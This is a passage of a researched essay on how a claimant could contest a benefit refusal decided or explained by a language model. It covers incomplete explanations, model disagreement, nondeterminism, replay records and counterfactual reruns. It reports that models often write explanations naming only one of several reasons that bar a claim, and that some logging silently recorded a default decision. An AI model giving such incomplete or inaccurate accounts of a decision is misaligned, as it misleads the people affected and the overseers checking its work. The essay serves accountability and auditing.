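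The most practical evidence may be the reasoning that the model wrote before deciding. If the agency keeps it and lets the claimant see it, she can compare it with the letter. Suppose the reasoning relies on the caseworker's note and the letter mentions only her dates of employment. She can point that out without an expert or the model's parameters, and the agency would have to explain why the letter left out the note. If the two match, that wouldn't hurt her case, since the letter may still omit the real cause.

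Even a letter that gives the real reason for refusing her claim may not be enough to get her paid. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that when several rules each bar a claim, a person can fix the one problem the letter names and still be refused under another rule.

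## Can a person use a true reason to get the decision changed?

In an invented application for public housing, a family has too much in assets and also owns a home it could live in. Arunkumar gave the application and the rules to a small language model, Gemma-4-12B, and asked it to explain the refusal. The model correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit, and it cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

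The real regulation, in eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, works the same way. It bars a family if its assets are over the limit or if it owns a suitable home that it has the right to live in and sell. The second bar has many exceptions. The home doesn't count if the family is offering it for sale, if a co-owner from outside the household lives there, or if the family shows that the home is unsafe, too small or too far from work. A family with a collapsing roof might well win on that point, but if it was told only about its assets, it has no reason to bring photographs of the roof to a hearing.

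The missing reason also hurts a family that wants to contest the refusal, because it could prove that the authority had miscounted its savings and still lose. According to *1.4.1 Basic Principles* in the Gillis Long Desk Manual, a legal-aid guide from Loyola University New Orleans, the authority's notice must be detailed enough for applicants to understand why it rejected them. A lawyer could argue that a notice giving only one of two reasons fails that test. But the regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Notification to applicants*, requires only "the basis" for the decision and doesn't expressly require every ground.

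### When one reason is enough

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval without changing what the person is asking for. Let x be the person's facts and D the decision rule, so that D(x) = refuse. Let Δ be the facts the explanation cites, except any that define the request itself, such as which student grant someone applied for. The explanation is recourse-valid if some y with D(y) = approve differs from x only in facts in Δ. The test is generous because the explanation doesn't have to identify which change would work.

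A reason, in this framework, is a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. The family has two, {assets} and {home}. To get an approval, it must change at least one fact in every reason that applies. An explanation that gives a single reason is therefore enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other one. {assets} and {home} share no facts, so the family needs to know both. By contrast, one set of rules that Arunkumar tested controls who can do what in a software repository. Its overlapping reasons for refusal all include the user's role, so a user who is given any one of them learns that the role matters.

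The same logic applies to contesting, except that a person can dispute facts she could never change. For example, public housing rules permanently exclude anyone with a lifetime sex-offender registration. A man can't remove his own registration, but he can prove that it belongs to someone else with the same name. Arunkumar found that in 86 percent of the possible housing refusals with several reasons, no change within the applicant's power would help, which leaves contesting as the only option. That figure counts every combination of facts equally, so it isn't a rate among real applicants.

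### What 20 models wrote

In this experiment, ordinary code applies the rules and the language model only explains the result. So Arunkumar could compute every true reason exactly, which nobody can do when a model makes the decision.

Four of the seven rule systems control access to documents and software. The other three are simplified versions of the federal rules on food benefits, student aid and public housing. Arunkumar drew 60 refusals from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420. Arunkumar then had 20 models explain them five times per prompt, though the larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. The models produced 141,750 explanations across several versions of the prompt. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log.

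In six of the seven systems, 95 to 100 percent of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by addressing only one of them. An obvious way to check an explanation is to see whether it gives a reason that really applied. Arunkumar measured how well this check separates explanations that offer a way to approval from those that don't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the smaller open-weight models, the check scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several. Among all explanations that gave at least one reason in full for a refusal with several, 37 percent left the person with no way to get approved.

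Using another language model as the checker didn't help if it was asked the same question. Three models acting as judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but their ratings were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones. When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts mentioned, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and the weakest judge scored 0.67. An agency that checks its letters only for accuracy would probably miss the problem too.

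Better models did much better. The table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid, by the number of reasons that applied.

| Reasons | 11 smaller open models | The same models, asked for every rule | 4 open models reasoning first | 5 leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

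The last row rests on only 34 refusals. Still, a claimant would benefit from finding out which model wrote her letter, since a cheap one may leave out most of what she needs. Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had room to improve, though the explanations got longer and usually included more facts irrelevant to the refusal. Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would have to change made almost no difference. The smaller models did best when the reasons were computed in code and the model was given the full list. Three small models then averaged 95 percent.

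Even a recourse-valid explanation may contain bad advice. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant and Arunkumar made exactly the changes they proposed, the request succeeded in only 8 to 56 percent of cases. The law doesn't always encourage lenders to give every reason. The official commentary on American credit rules says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so a lender could follow it and leave out a fifth reason that bars the loan by itself.

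### An error somewhere nearby

A person contesting a decision has to show that it was wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard tools for explaining models can't show this. Their argument is about models trained on a fixed list of facts, such as income and age, rather than language models. Using German credit data, they trained a deliberately overcomplicated model that refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model plainly made a mistake. But the mistake may have been approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

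They prove the point with a simple example. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying equals her score, from 0 to 1, and the bank wants to lend to anyone at 0.5 or above. A bad model instead approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant with a score of 0.20 learns that 0.26 would have been enough, and complains that she should get the same answer as someone with such a similar score. She is right, but the bank should have refused both of them because both scores are below 0.5.

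That example uses a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change that would have flipped the decision. Two other common methods have the same limit. Anchors finds conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar people. LIME estimates which way each fact pushes the model's prediction in similar cases. It can show even less, because a prediction can be inaccurate without any decision being wrong. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so a deployer can admit to one and still uphold the refusal. The loan result would still be a good reason for someone to review the file.

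Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should get a decision reversed by the decider's own standards: wrong facts about the person, overlooked evidence, and equally good models that disagree. They admit that this works best when both sides want the right answer. An agency that saves money by refusing people may not want the right answer.

### Wrong facts

If a person proves that a recorded fact is false and that the system would have decided differently given the correct fact, the deployer can defend the decision only by disputing its own model's output. The woman whose unemployment claim a model refused would have to prove both.

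A person can disprove a false claim using only the letter if the letter states the claim, as Adé could with her supposed work on robot panels. But the letter may leave out the claim that led to the decision. The Gillis Long Desk Manual warns that many refusals of housing assistance rest on inaccurate or outdated information, and it tells lawyers to ask for the family's file when they request a review.

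If a language model made the decision, she needs the file as the model received it, which may differ from the agency's copy. The agency may hold a correct letter from her employer while the prompt contains an unreadable scan of it, or somebody else's letter. The model can also misread an accurate prompt, for example by taking "we let her go" for a resignation. In that case the documents are correct, and the error appears only in what the model wrote about them.

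It is sometimes easy to show that the error mattered. If the law depends on whether she quit, and the refusal is based on a false statement that she did, nobody needs to run the model again. But if the error was a wrong job title or a missing month of work, she would need access to the system to test whether correcting it changes the decision. She also needs to check for a second ground for refusal, since correcting a date won't help if her earnings were too low anyway.

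### Overlooked evidence

Sometimes a decision is reasonable given the facts the system had, but the person has other evidence that settles the matter. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. The researchers appeal to the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that a decider who makes the best possible use of information will, on average, make no more mistakes with extra evidence than without it. No real model meets that standard, so adding a document to a prompt could make its answer worse. That risk is a reason to give new evidence to a capable reviewer rather than ignore it.

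The woman can start trying to get the decision changed with only the letter, because she has the evidence herself. Suppose her employer sent her a text telling her not to come back. She would have to explain why the text changes the result, and that may be enough if the reviewer is free to decide differently.

Proving that the system overlooked the message the first time is harder. A conventional credit model has a fixed list of inputs, and anyone who sees the list knows what the model couldn't have used. A language model can take in any text, so the agency can reply that the system reviewed her whole file. The prompt would show whether the system received the message. If it did, only tests could show whether the message affected the answer.

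### Equally good models that disagree

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where competing models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about the same people. If a deployer's model refuses a person whom a competing model would have approved, and the deployer had no good reason to prefer its model, she can fairly ask why the choice of model should decide her case.

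Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose 100 equally good models look at one claim, and 70 refuse it while 30 grant it. If the claimant is eligible, 70 models are wrong, and if she isn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her:

P(wrong) ≥ min(share refusing, share granting).

The bound is correct, but it helps her less than it seems to, because it applies only before anyone knows what the chosen model decided. Once she has a refusal, that refusal and the other 69 are either all right or all wrong, and the disagreement doesn't show which. The disagreement seems a strong reason for someone to decide her case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal outright than a false fact that changed the result would be.

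This 70 percent also differs from her denial rate, which came from running a single model repeatedly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that leading models each made highly consistent choices when asked about the same medical case many times, but that priorities differed substantially between models. So even if one model refuses her a hundred times, an equally good one might decide differently. A single model can also be inconsistent. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had software rewrite consumer complaints in different styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about compensation 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system. These percentages don't measure how often rival models would disagree.

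Disagreement among models is the hardest of the three kinds of evidence for her to get. She can't find it in the letter or the prompt. She could paste her papers into a different chatbot and might get the answer that she qualifies, but the agency would reply that nobody has tested that chatbot on unemployment appeals. She needs other systems that pass the agency's own test. Two systems that both just meet Nevada's nine-in-ten standard would disagree in 20 percent of cases if they never made the same mistake, 18 percent if their mistakes were independent (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and none if they always made the same mistakes.

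Real disagreement is probably lower, because separately trained models often give very similar answers. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks. They found that the models resembled one another but rarely all rejected the same person, and that changing the prompt was enough to alter some of a single model's predictions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that the problem may be far milder than worst-case calculations suggest, even when many good models exist. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which trained 1,500 medical models, reports that conflicts became less common as larger models grew more accurate.

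The result also depends on who picks the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excessive agreement depends on which models and cases are included and how much agreement one expects by chance. An agency's expert could compare three near-identical versions of one product and report almost no disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models drawn at random from plausible, high-performing ones, without reference to the person's details, and want people told the result for their own case. They concede that training several models is expensive. This is less of a problem with language models, because an agency can rent a rival model for one file, though it would still have to test that model on past cases.

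This kind of arbitrariness is easier to defend in hiring than in the case of the woman with the refusal letter. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, 2025), the philosophers Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary hiring decisions are not in themselves a legal or moral problem, and that it would be more worrying if every employer used the same system and rejected the same people. Their argument is persuasive for jobs, since few applicants are entitled to any particular one and most can try elsewhere. But the woman has only one agency to apply to, and if she meets the conditions, the law entitles her to the money.

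## Can the same decision be produced again?

The woman claiming unemployment benefit can't easily find out whether another model would have approved her claim. She could more realistically ask the agency to rerun the claim on its own model. If nobody could reproduce the refusal, she would have a similar complaint to Houston's teachers, who complained that they couldn't reproduce their scores.

A replay might produce her letter word for word, or a different letter that still refuses her, perhaps for another reason. Someone who hasn't been paid cares most about whether the replay refuses her again. Identical wording is useful mainly as a sign that nothing else has changed. Neither result means much unless someone can show that the same model wrote both letters.

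### Why identical runs differ

The obvious reason the same prompt can produce different decisions is sampling, in which software picks each token partly at random. The software draws its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a sampled output is therefore repeatable if the seed, model, prompt, software and arithmetic all stay the same. An agency could also set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

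Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output, because the arithmetic can vary between runs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in which the same eight numbers can produce 102 different totals, depending on the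 order in which they are added.

The order of the additions changes because servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so whether the woman's replay matches her letter may depend on how many other people were using the model at the same moment, even though their data isn't mixed with hers.

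A tiny change in the tokens' scores usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But if two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in *BlockLock*. At the 280th step of an answer, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which changed the model's choice and everything after it.

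Thinking Machines Lab measured how much text can vary in this way. It gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company next replaced the parts of the software that do the additions, so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. After that, all 1,000 texts were the same.

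The eighty texts don't amount to eighty different decisions, and both birthplaces are correct. Batch size doesn't fully explain the variation. Qi and colleagues processed one request at a time on an NVIDIA H100 chip and still got different texts from identical runs. The differences stopped when they switched off one of the chip's standard software components.

### The price of an exact repeat

Batch invariance makes a model slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small model on one chip wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with ordinary software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. That is 62 percent more time than the ordinary software, or 38 percent fewer answers per second. (Later papers give other figures. Didenko and colleagues, for instance, put the loss of speed at roughly 33 percent.)

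An agency could easily accept a delay of a few hundredths of a second per letter. The delay matters more to a company that serves millions of users from the same machines, and when an agency rents a model, the company usually decides whether to accept it.

Newer methods try to make results repeatable while slowing generation less. Qi and colleagues built BlockLock, which keeps the batch size and layout fixed for one chosen request, so the other requests can change without affecting its result. In their tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the faster of its two versions took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. The result is guaranteed to repeat only if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. They also describe LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, checks it against a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two differ. CoRun reads each prompt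 separately, then generates text in batches of a fixed shape. Their imitation of CoRun took about three times as long as ordinary batching.

An agency would have to adopt one of these methods before it decides any claims. If it ran the woman's file in an ordinary batch and switched to a repeatable system only when she complained, the new system would produce the same letter every time, but that letter might differ from the one she received.

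### How often the decision itself changes

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on legal questions. The researchers took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had a model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three leading models of the time which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 chose each side at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

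These cases are deliberately hard, and a question counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed. The models also agreed with the real courts only about half the time. But a legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only a different weighing of the arguments. This is worse for a claimant than a clear mistake, because her letter may contain no error she can point to, and a letter with the opposite decision would have been just as well argued.

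Current models seem more consistent on easier legal work. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models 30 questions about confidentiality agreements, such as whether a contract permits copying, and sent each question 12 times in an identical request. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on one question, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on six.

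A model that only summarizes a file can be inconsistent too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes running a model twice on the same court judgments, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The two sets of legal issues it extracted matched at 78.3 percent, on a measure that penalizes both missing and extra items. The model matched a human expert about as well. An official who relies on such a summary might therefore consider different issues depending on the run.

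Most other measurements come from tests in which a model judges chatbots' answers. These aren't legal cases, but the model still has to read text and reach a verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four models ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud service. On one set of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 percent. Counting only the comparisons on which Gemini gave different verdicts across runs, its figure was about 40 percent.

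In other studies, how often a decision repeats varies with the material. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.54 percent agreement across five runs at temperature zero. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tested models built specifically to output decisions, reports the same decision in 96 to 100 percent of repeated requests. But in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 percent of outcomes changed on an identical rerun. That study deliberately compared two chatbots of similar quality, so many of the verdicts were close. Sampling generally causes more variation than rounding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier tests in which models repeated more than 95 percent of their verdicts at temperature zero and as few as 70 percent at temperature one.

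Ayyagari also found that Gemini's overall ranking of the chatbots hardly changed from run to run, because the individual changes largely canceled out. Similarly, an agency's model might get nine in ten claims right in every test, while some of the claimants it wrongly refuses differ from one test to the next.

The changes happen mostly in close cases. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's probability moves when only the other requests in the batch change. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that whenever its main decision model changed a verdict between repeated runs, the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

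Fu and colleagues suggest that one run might be enough to estimate how unstable an output is, if the agency saves the token probabilities. It could do this with little effort where the service reveals them. But if the model reasons before answering, the probability of the word "refuse" can mislead, because a near-tie between "left" and "lost" in the reasoning may already have determined the decision. The agency would need to save the probabilities for the reasoning as well.

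### When the model has gone

A simpler problem with a replay months later is that the model may have changed. Software often requests a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered in its main runs. It could name the version only because a separate test on the same day had recorded it.

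*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that a provider may replace a model without announcing it or changing its name. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice changes on its side. Even with both, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results.

Providers also withdraw old versions. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google withdrew the older one during the study. A benefits appeal can easily last longer than the study did. Once a hosted version is gone, nobody outside the company can rerun the decision, however good the agency's records are.

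An agency that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy of the parameters, and it should also keep the software that runs them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a test in which two hosting services ran the same open-weight model with the same prompt and no sampling. They returned the same verdict in only 217 of 279 cases.

### What the decision record must hold

A language model can also look things up while it works, for example by searching a wage database. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs of models that used such tools on invented financial cases. In one task, one model reached the same decision in all three runs on 84 percent of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. In one case, all three runs put a faulty trading record in quarantine, but only one also called the tool for alerting a person.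 A replay of the woman's case could likewise end in the same refusal after the model had consulted different documents.

Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the model queries the tools again, from a replay that uses saved results. Suppose her employer has corrected her dates of employment since the refusal. A live rerun might grant her claim, but nobody could tell whether the result differed because the original decision was faulty or because the data had changed. To find out, the agency would have to give the model the results the database returned on the day of the refusal.

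The record therefore has to cover much more than the letter. Some of it is out of reach if the agency rents the model.

| What to keep | What it is for | If another company hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the instructions, the retrieved passages and the file as the model received it | Finding missing papers, misread scans and wrong law | The agency can keep it |
| Each tool request and its result, including errors and repeated attempts | Separating a faulty decision from changed data | The agency can keep whatever passes through its own software |
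| The exact model version | Knowing what to replay | The agency has only what the provider reports |
| The settings actually sent, such as temperature and seed | Repeating the run | The agency can keep them, but they don't guarantee the same output |
| The complete output, and the decision that software extracted from it | Checking the letter against what the model wrote | The agency can keep the output, except for any reasoning the provider withholds |
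| The parameters, serving software, hardware and batch layout | Reproducing the text exactly | The provider controls them |

The EU's postponed logging duties don't spell out most of this. Even detailed logs can be wrong. Some logs that Khatchadourian analyzed recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent a temperature and the models had run on their default setting. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered the last option on its list without logging that it had done so. If a benefits system did the same and "refuse" was last on its list, a claimant could lose because the software failed to read an answer in her favor.

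The files also need to be organized. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor got the records of 44 runs of a financial system. It could replay all 44 decisions when the files were in order of stage and linked to one another, but none when the same files were in no particular order.

An agency may want to keep less of the record to protect privacy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that by default stores only a hash of each prompt and response, a short code that changes if the text does. A hash can expose tampering, but the woman couldn't read it to find out what information the model had about her, so the agency would have to keep the text as well.

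### Proving which model wrote the letter

The agency writes its own record, so she may reasonably ask for evidence that the model named in it produced her letter. If the system is exactly repeatable, an independent expert who can get the model's parameters can run the prompt again and compare the texts. A match over several hundred tokens would be very strong evidence, because a different model would almost never produce the same words throughout. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since a change of hardware could also cause it.

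If the letter can't be reproduced exactly, the expert can feed it back to the named model and check the probability the model assigns to each token. At temperature zero, every token in a genuine letter should be the model's most probable token or nearly tied with it. A letter from another model would soon contain words that the named model would not have produced. This check tolerates small rounding differences. It is weaker for sampled text, because a genuine letter may then contain some unlikely words. The expert also needs either the model's parameters or a provider willing to disclose the probabilities.

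People who have neither can test the service from the outside. Fu and colleagues mention earlier work that compares outputs from repeated queries to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. But such a test shows what the service is running now, and her refusal may be a year old. Different answers also don't prove that a provider swapped the model, since the two hosting services disagreed in 62 of 279 cases.

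A provider could instead sign each output at the time it produces it, or use secure hardware that certifies which software ran. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular set of parameters produced an output without revealing the parameters, though for large models this takes far more computing than the original run. Depositing a hash of the record with an outside body on the day of the decision would take much less computing. It would stop the agency from rewriting the record after she complained, though it wouldn't show that the record was true.

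*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) calls for AI systems that anyone can rebuild bit for bit from their declared ingredients, including the training data. That would help people who want to know how a model got its parameters. But someone checking a single refusal only needs to know that the replay used the same parameters as the original.

None of these checks can show that the agency ran her file through the model only once. If it ran the file five times and kept a refusal, the refusal letter would still pass every check. A log of every run would help if somebody other than the agency kept it.

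### A wrong decision can repeat perfectly

Even a perfect replay from a verified model shows only that the system is consistent, and a consistent system can repeat the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues put each of 30 contract questions to the models 12 times, in four slightly different formats. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 questions, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent, giving the same answer every time on 25 questions, but it was wrong every time on only one. Taking a majority vote over several runs produced small and uncertain gains, because a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

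Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models general-knowledge questions ten times each at a low temperature. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer at least nine times on 98 percent of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 18 percent of all the questions. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picking out genes from experimental data returned nearly identical lists on every run, but some of those lists shared no genes with the result of the standard statistical method.

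An agency therefore claims too much when it cites a successful replay as confirmation of a refusal. The replay is good evidence that nobody altered the record and that the letter wasn't a freak result of rounding, but it isn't evidence of whether she is eligible.

Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that exact repeatability does harm because it hides a model's uncertainty. At temperature zero on batch-invariant software, the woman's denial rate could rise from 70% to 100% even though nothing about her claim had changed. They would prefer a system whose outputs vary in a stable pattern, so that about 70 of every 100 runs would end in denial whenever anyone checked.

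Their argument is mostly about measuring what models can do, and it is less convincing as a case against exact replay in public decisions. Without a repeatable run, an investigator who changes one fact in the file can't be sure that the change caused a different result. An agency could make the decision on a repeatable system and also sample the same file several dozen times, which would give it both an exact replay and a measure of how close the case was.

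## Can the decision be rerun with one fact changed?

A counterfactual rerun is a replay with one fact in the file changed, to test whether that fact affected the decision. If the woman claiming unemployment benefit suspects that a caseworker's doubtful note led to the refusal, the agency can delete the note and run the file again, a thousand times if necessary. The agency couldn't test a human official this way, because the official would remember the file and might guess why it had come back.

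A person's decision can't be rerun with one fact changed, so researchers who study discrimination by people have had to compare many decisions. In a well-known 2004 experiment, economists sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Each employer received only a few résumés, so the experiment measured discrimination across many employers and couldn't show why one of them had turned down one person. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) takes the 2004 experiment as a model. With a language model, that kind of experiment can be run on a single file.

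### How many runs it takes

If the agency deletes the note and a single rerun approves her claim, that is only weak evidence that the note caused the denial. Her denial rate was 0.7, so 30 percent of reruns would approve her claim even if the note had no effect. If deleting the note lowered the rate to 0.6, 40 percent would. An approval is therefore only a third more likely in the second case than in the first, and another denial would be even weaker evidence that the note had no effect.

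The effect of a fact is the difference between two denial rates, p₀ for the original file and p₁ for the file with the fact changed. To estimate it, the agency has to run both versions many times. The number of runs needed for each version is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when the fact has no effect (5 percent significance). The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size (80 percent power). To detect a fall from 0.70 to 0.60, the agency needs about 356 runs of each version, or 712 in all.

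| Denial rate with the fact changed (0.70 without) | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 24 |
| 0.50 | 93 |
| 0.60 | 356 |
| 0.65 | 1,377 |
| 0.68 | about 8,400 |

If changing a fact usually reverses the decision, a few reruns will show it. But thousands of runs are needed on one person's file to detect a difference of two or three percentage points in how often the model reaches a given decision, which is the typical size in the discrimination audits described below.

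At temperature zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a different answer probably comes from the edit, but the edit may have tipped a close decision for some trivial reason. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge 24,024 pairs of job candidates at temperature zero, with only the name differing within each pair. In 953 pairs only the candidate with the White-sounding name went forward, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name did. If, as a rough guess, a new name flips 443 decisions in each direction for reasons unrelated to race, then race explains only 510 of the 953 rejections of candidates with Black-sounding names, or 54 percent. One of those rejected candidates could barely show that race was more likely than not the cause.

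The same numbers are overwhelming evidence about the model. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired data, compares the counts b and c by computing (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). The result here is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

### Keeping the luck the same

When the model samples, researchers can remove some of the noise by giving both versions of the file the same luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that adds a random number uₜ to the logarithm of each token's probability pₜ, and picks the token for which

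log pₜ + uₜ

is highest. The random numbers follow a particular distribution, the Gumbel, which ensures that the sampler picks each token as often as its probability requires. The software saves the state of its random number generator, so it can produce the same numbers again after the edit. If the sampler originally picked "refuse", and the edit doesn't make "refuse" less likely relative to the alternatives, it will pick "refuse" again.

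Suppose the whole decision is a single token. If the note had no effect, a rerun with the same random numbers would always refuse the woman's claim, whereas a rerun with new ones would approve it 30 percent of the time. If deleting the note lowers her denial rate from 0.7 to 0.6, one refusal in seven becomes an approval (0.1 / 0.7), and the note is responsible for all of those changes. Unlike a comparison of denial rates, this rerun shows only whether she would have been approved without the note, given the same random numbers. That is probably what she wants to know, but in six cases out of seven the answer would be no, and she could fairly reply that the note still raised her risk of refusal.

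Sharing the random numbers also saves runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used the method to compare different models and needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. When two results tend to rise and fall together, the difference between them varies less. In the single-token example, about 80 pairs of runs would do the work of 356 runs of each version. (In a case that simple, the agency could also just read off the two probabilities, if the service reveals them.)

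Real decision letters are much longer, and the method works less well on them. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and reran the model with the same random numbers. The two stories matched for a couple of sentences and then diverged. Lyra loses everyone she loves, while Maeve gets her lost sailor back. The name change did cause the new ending, but it's hard to believe that the model is biased against the name Lyra. Once the texts differ in length, the random numbers also fall at different points in the two stories, so reusing them no longer holds chance constant in any useful sense.

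Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) add in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the method favors repeating the same tokens, whatever they mean. In their example, a player facing a bear picks option 2, which is to hide. When the bear becomes a lion, option 2 is to confront it, and reusing the random numbers makes that reckless choice more likely. The same could happen to a claimant if "B" meant "refuse" in one version of a form and "grant" in another. Pona and colleagues propose classifying each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carrying over that category instead of the token.

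The answer can also depend on the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues point out that two samplers can give every token the same probability and still lead to different results for what the model would have written after an edit, even with the same claimant and model. If nobody saved the random numbers, researchers can only infer which ones fit the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. Many sets of numbers usually fit, so researchers get a range of possible letters.

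For a dispute over benefits, the difference between two denial rates seems the better measure. It doesn't depend on the sampler's design, and the agency can estimate it even if it saved only the file and the prompt, as long as the model is still available.

### One fact in a file full of prose

A benefits file is mostly prose, so it can be unclear what changing one fact would involve.

If the agency changes the woman's name to test whether her ethnicity counted against her, the languages she speaks or a reference from her temple may still make her background obvious. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models 620 versions of invented résumés, all listing English as the only language. The models identified the intended background from the descriptions of hobbies and community work about 76 percent of the time, and every time when the clues were explicit. Changing a name also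 leaves dialect intact, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made covertly racist decisions from dialect alone.

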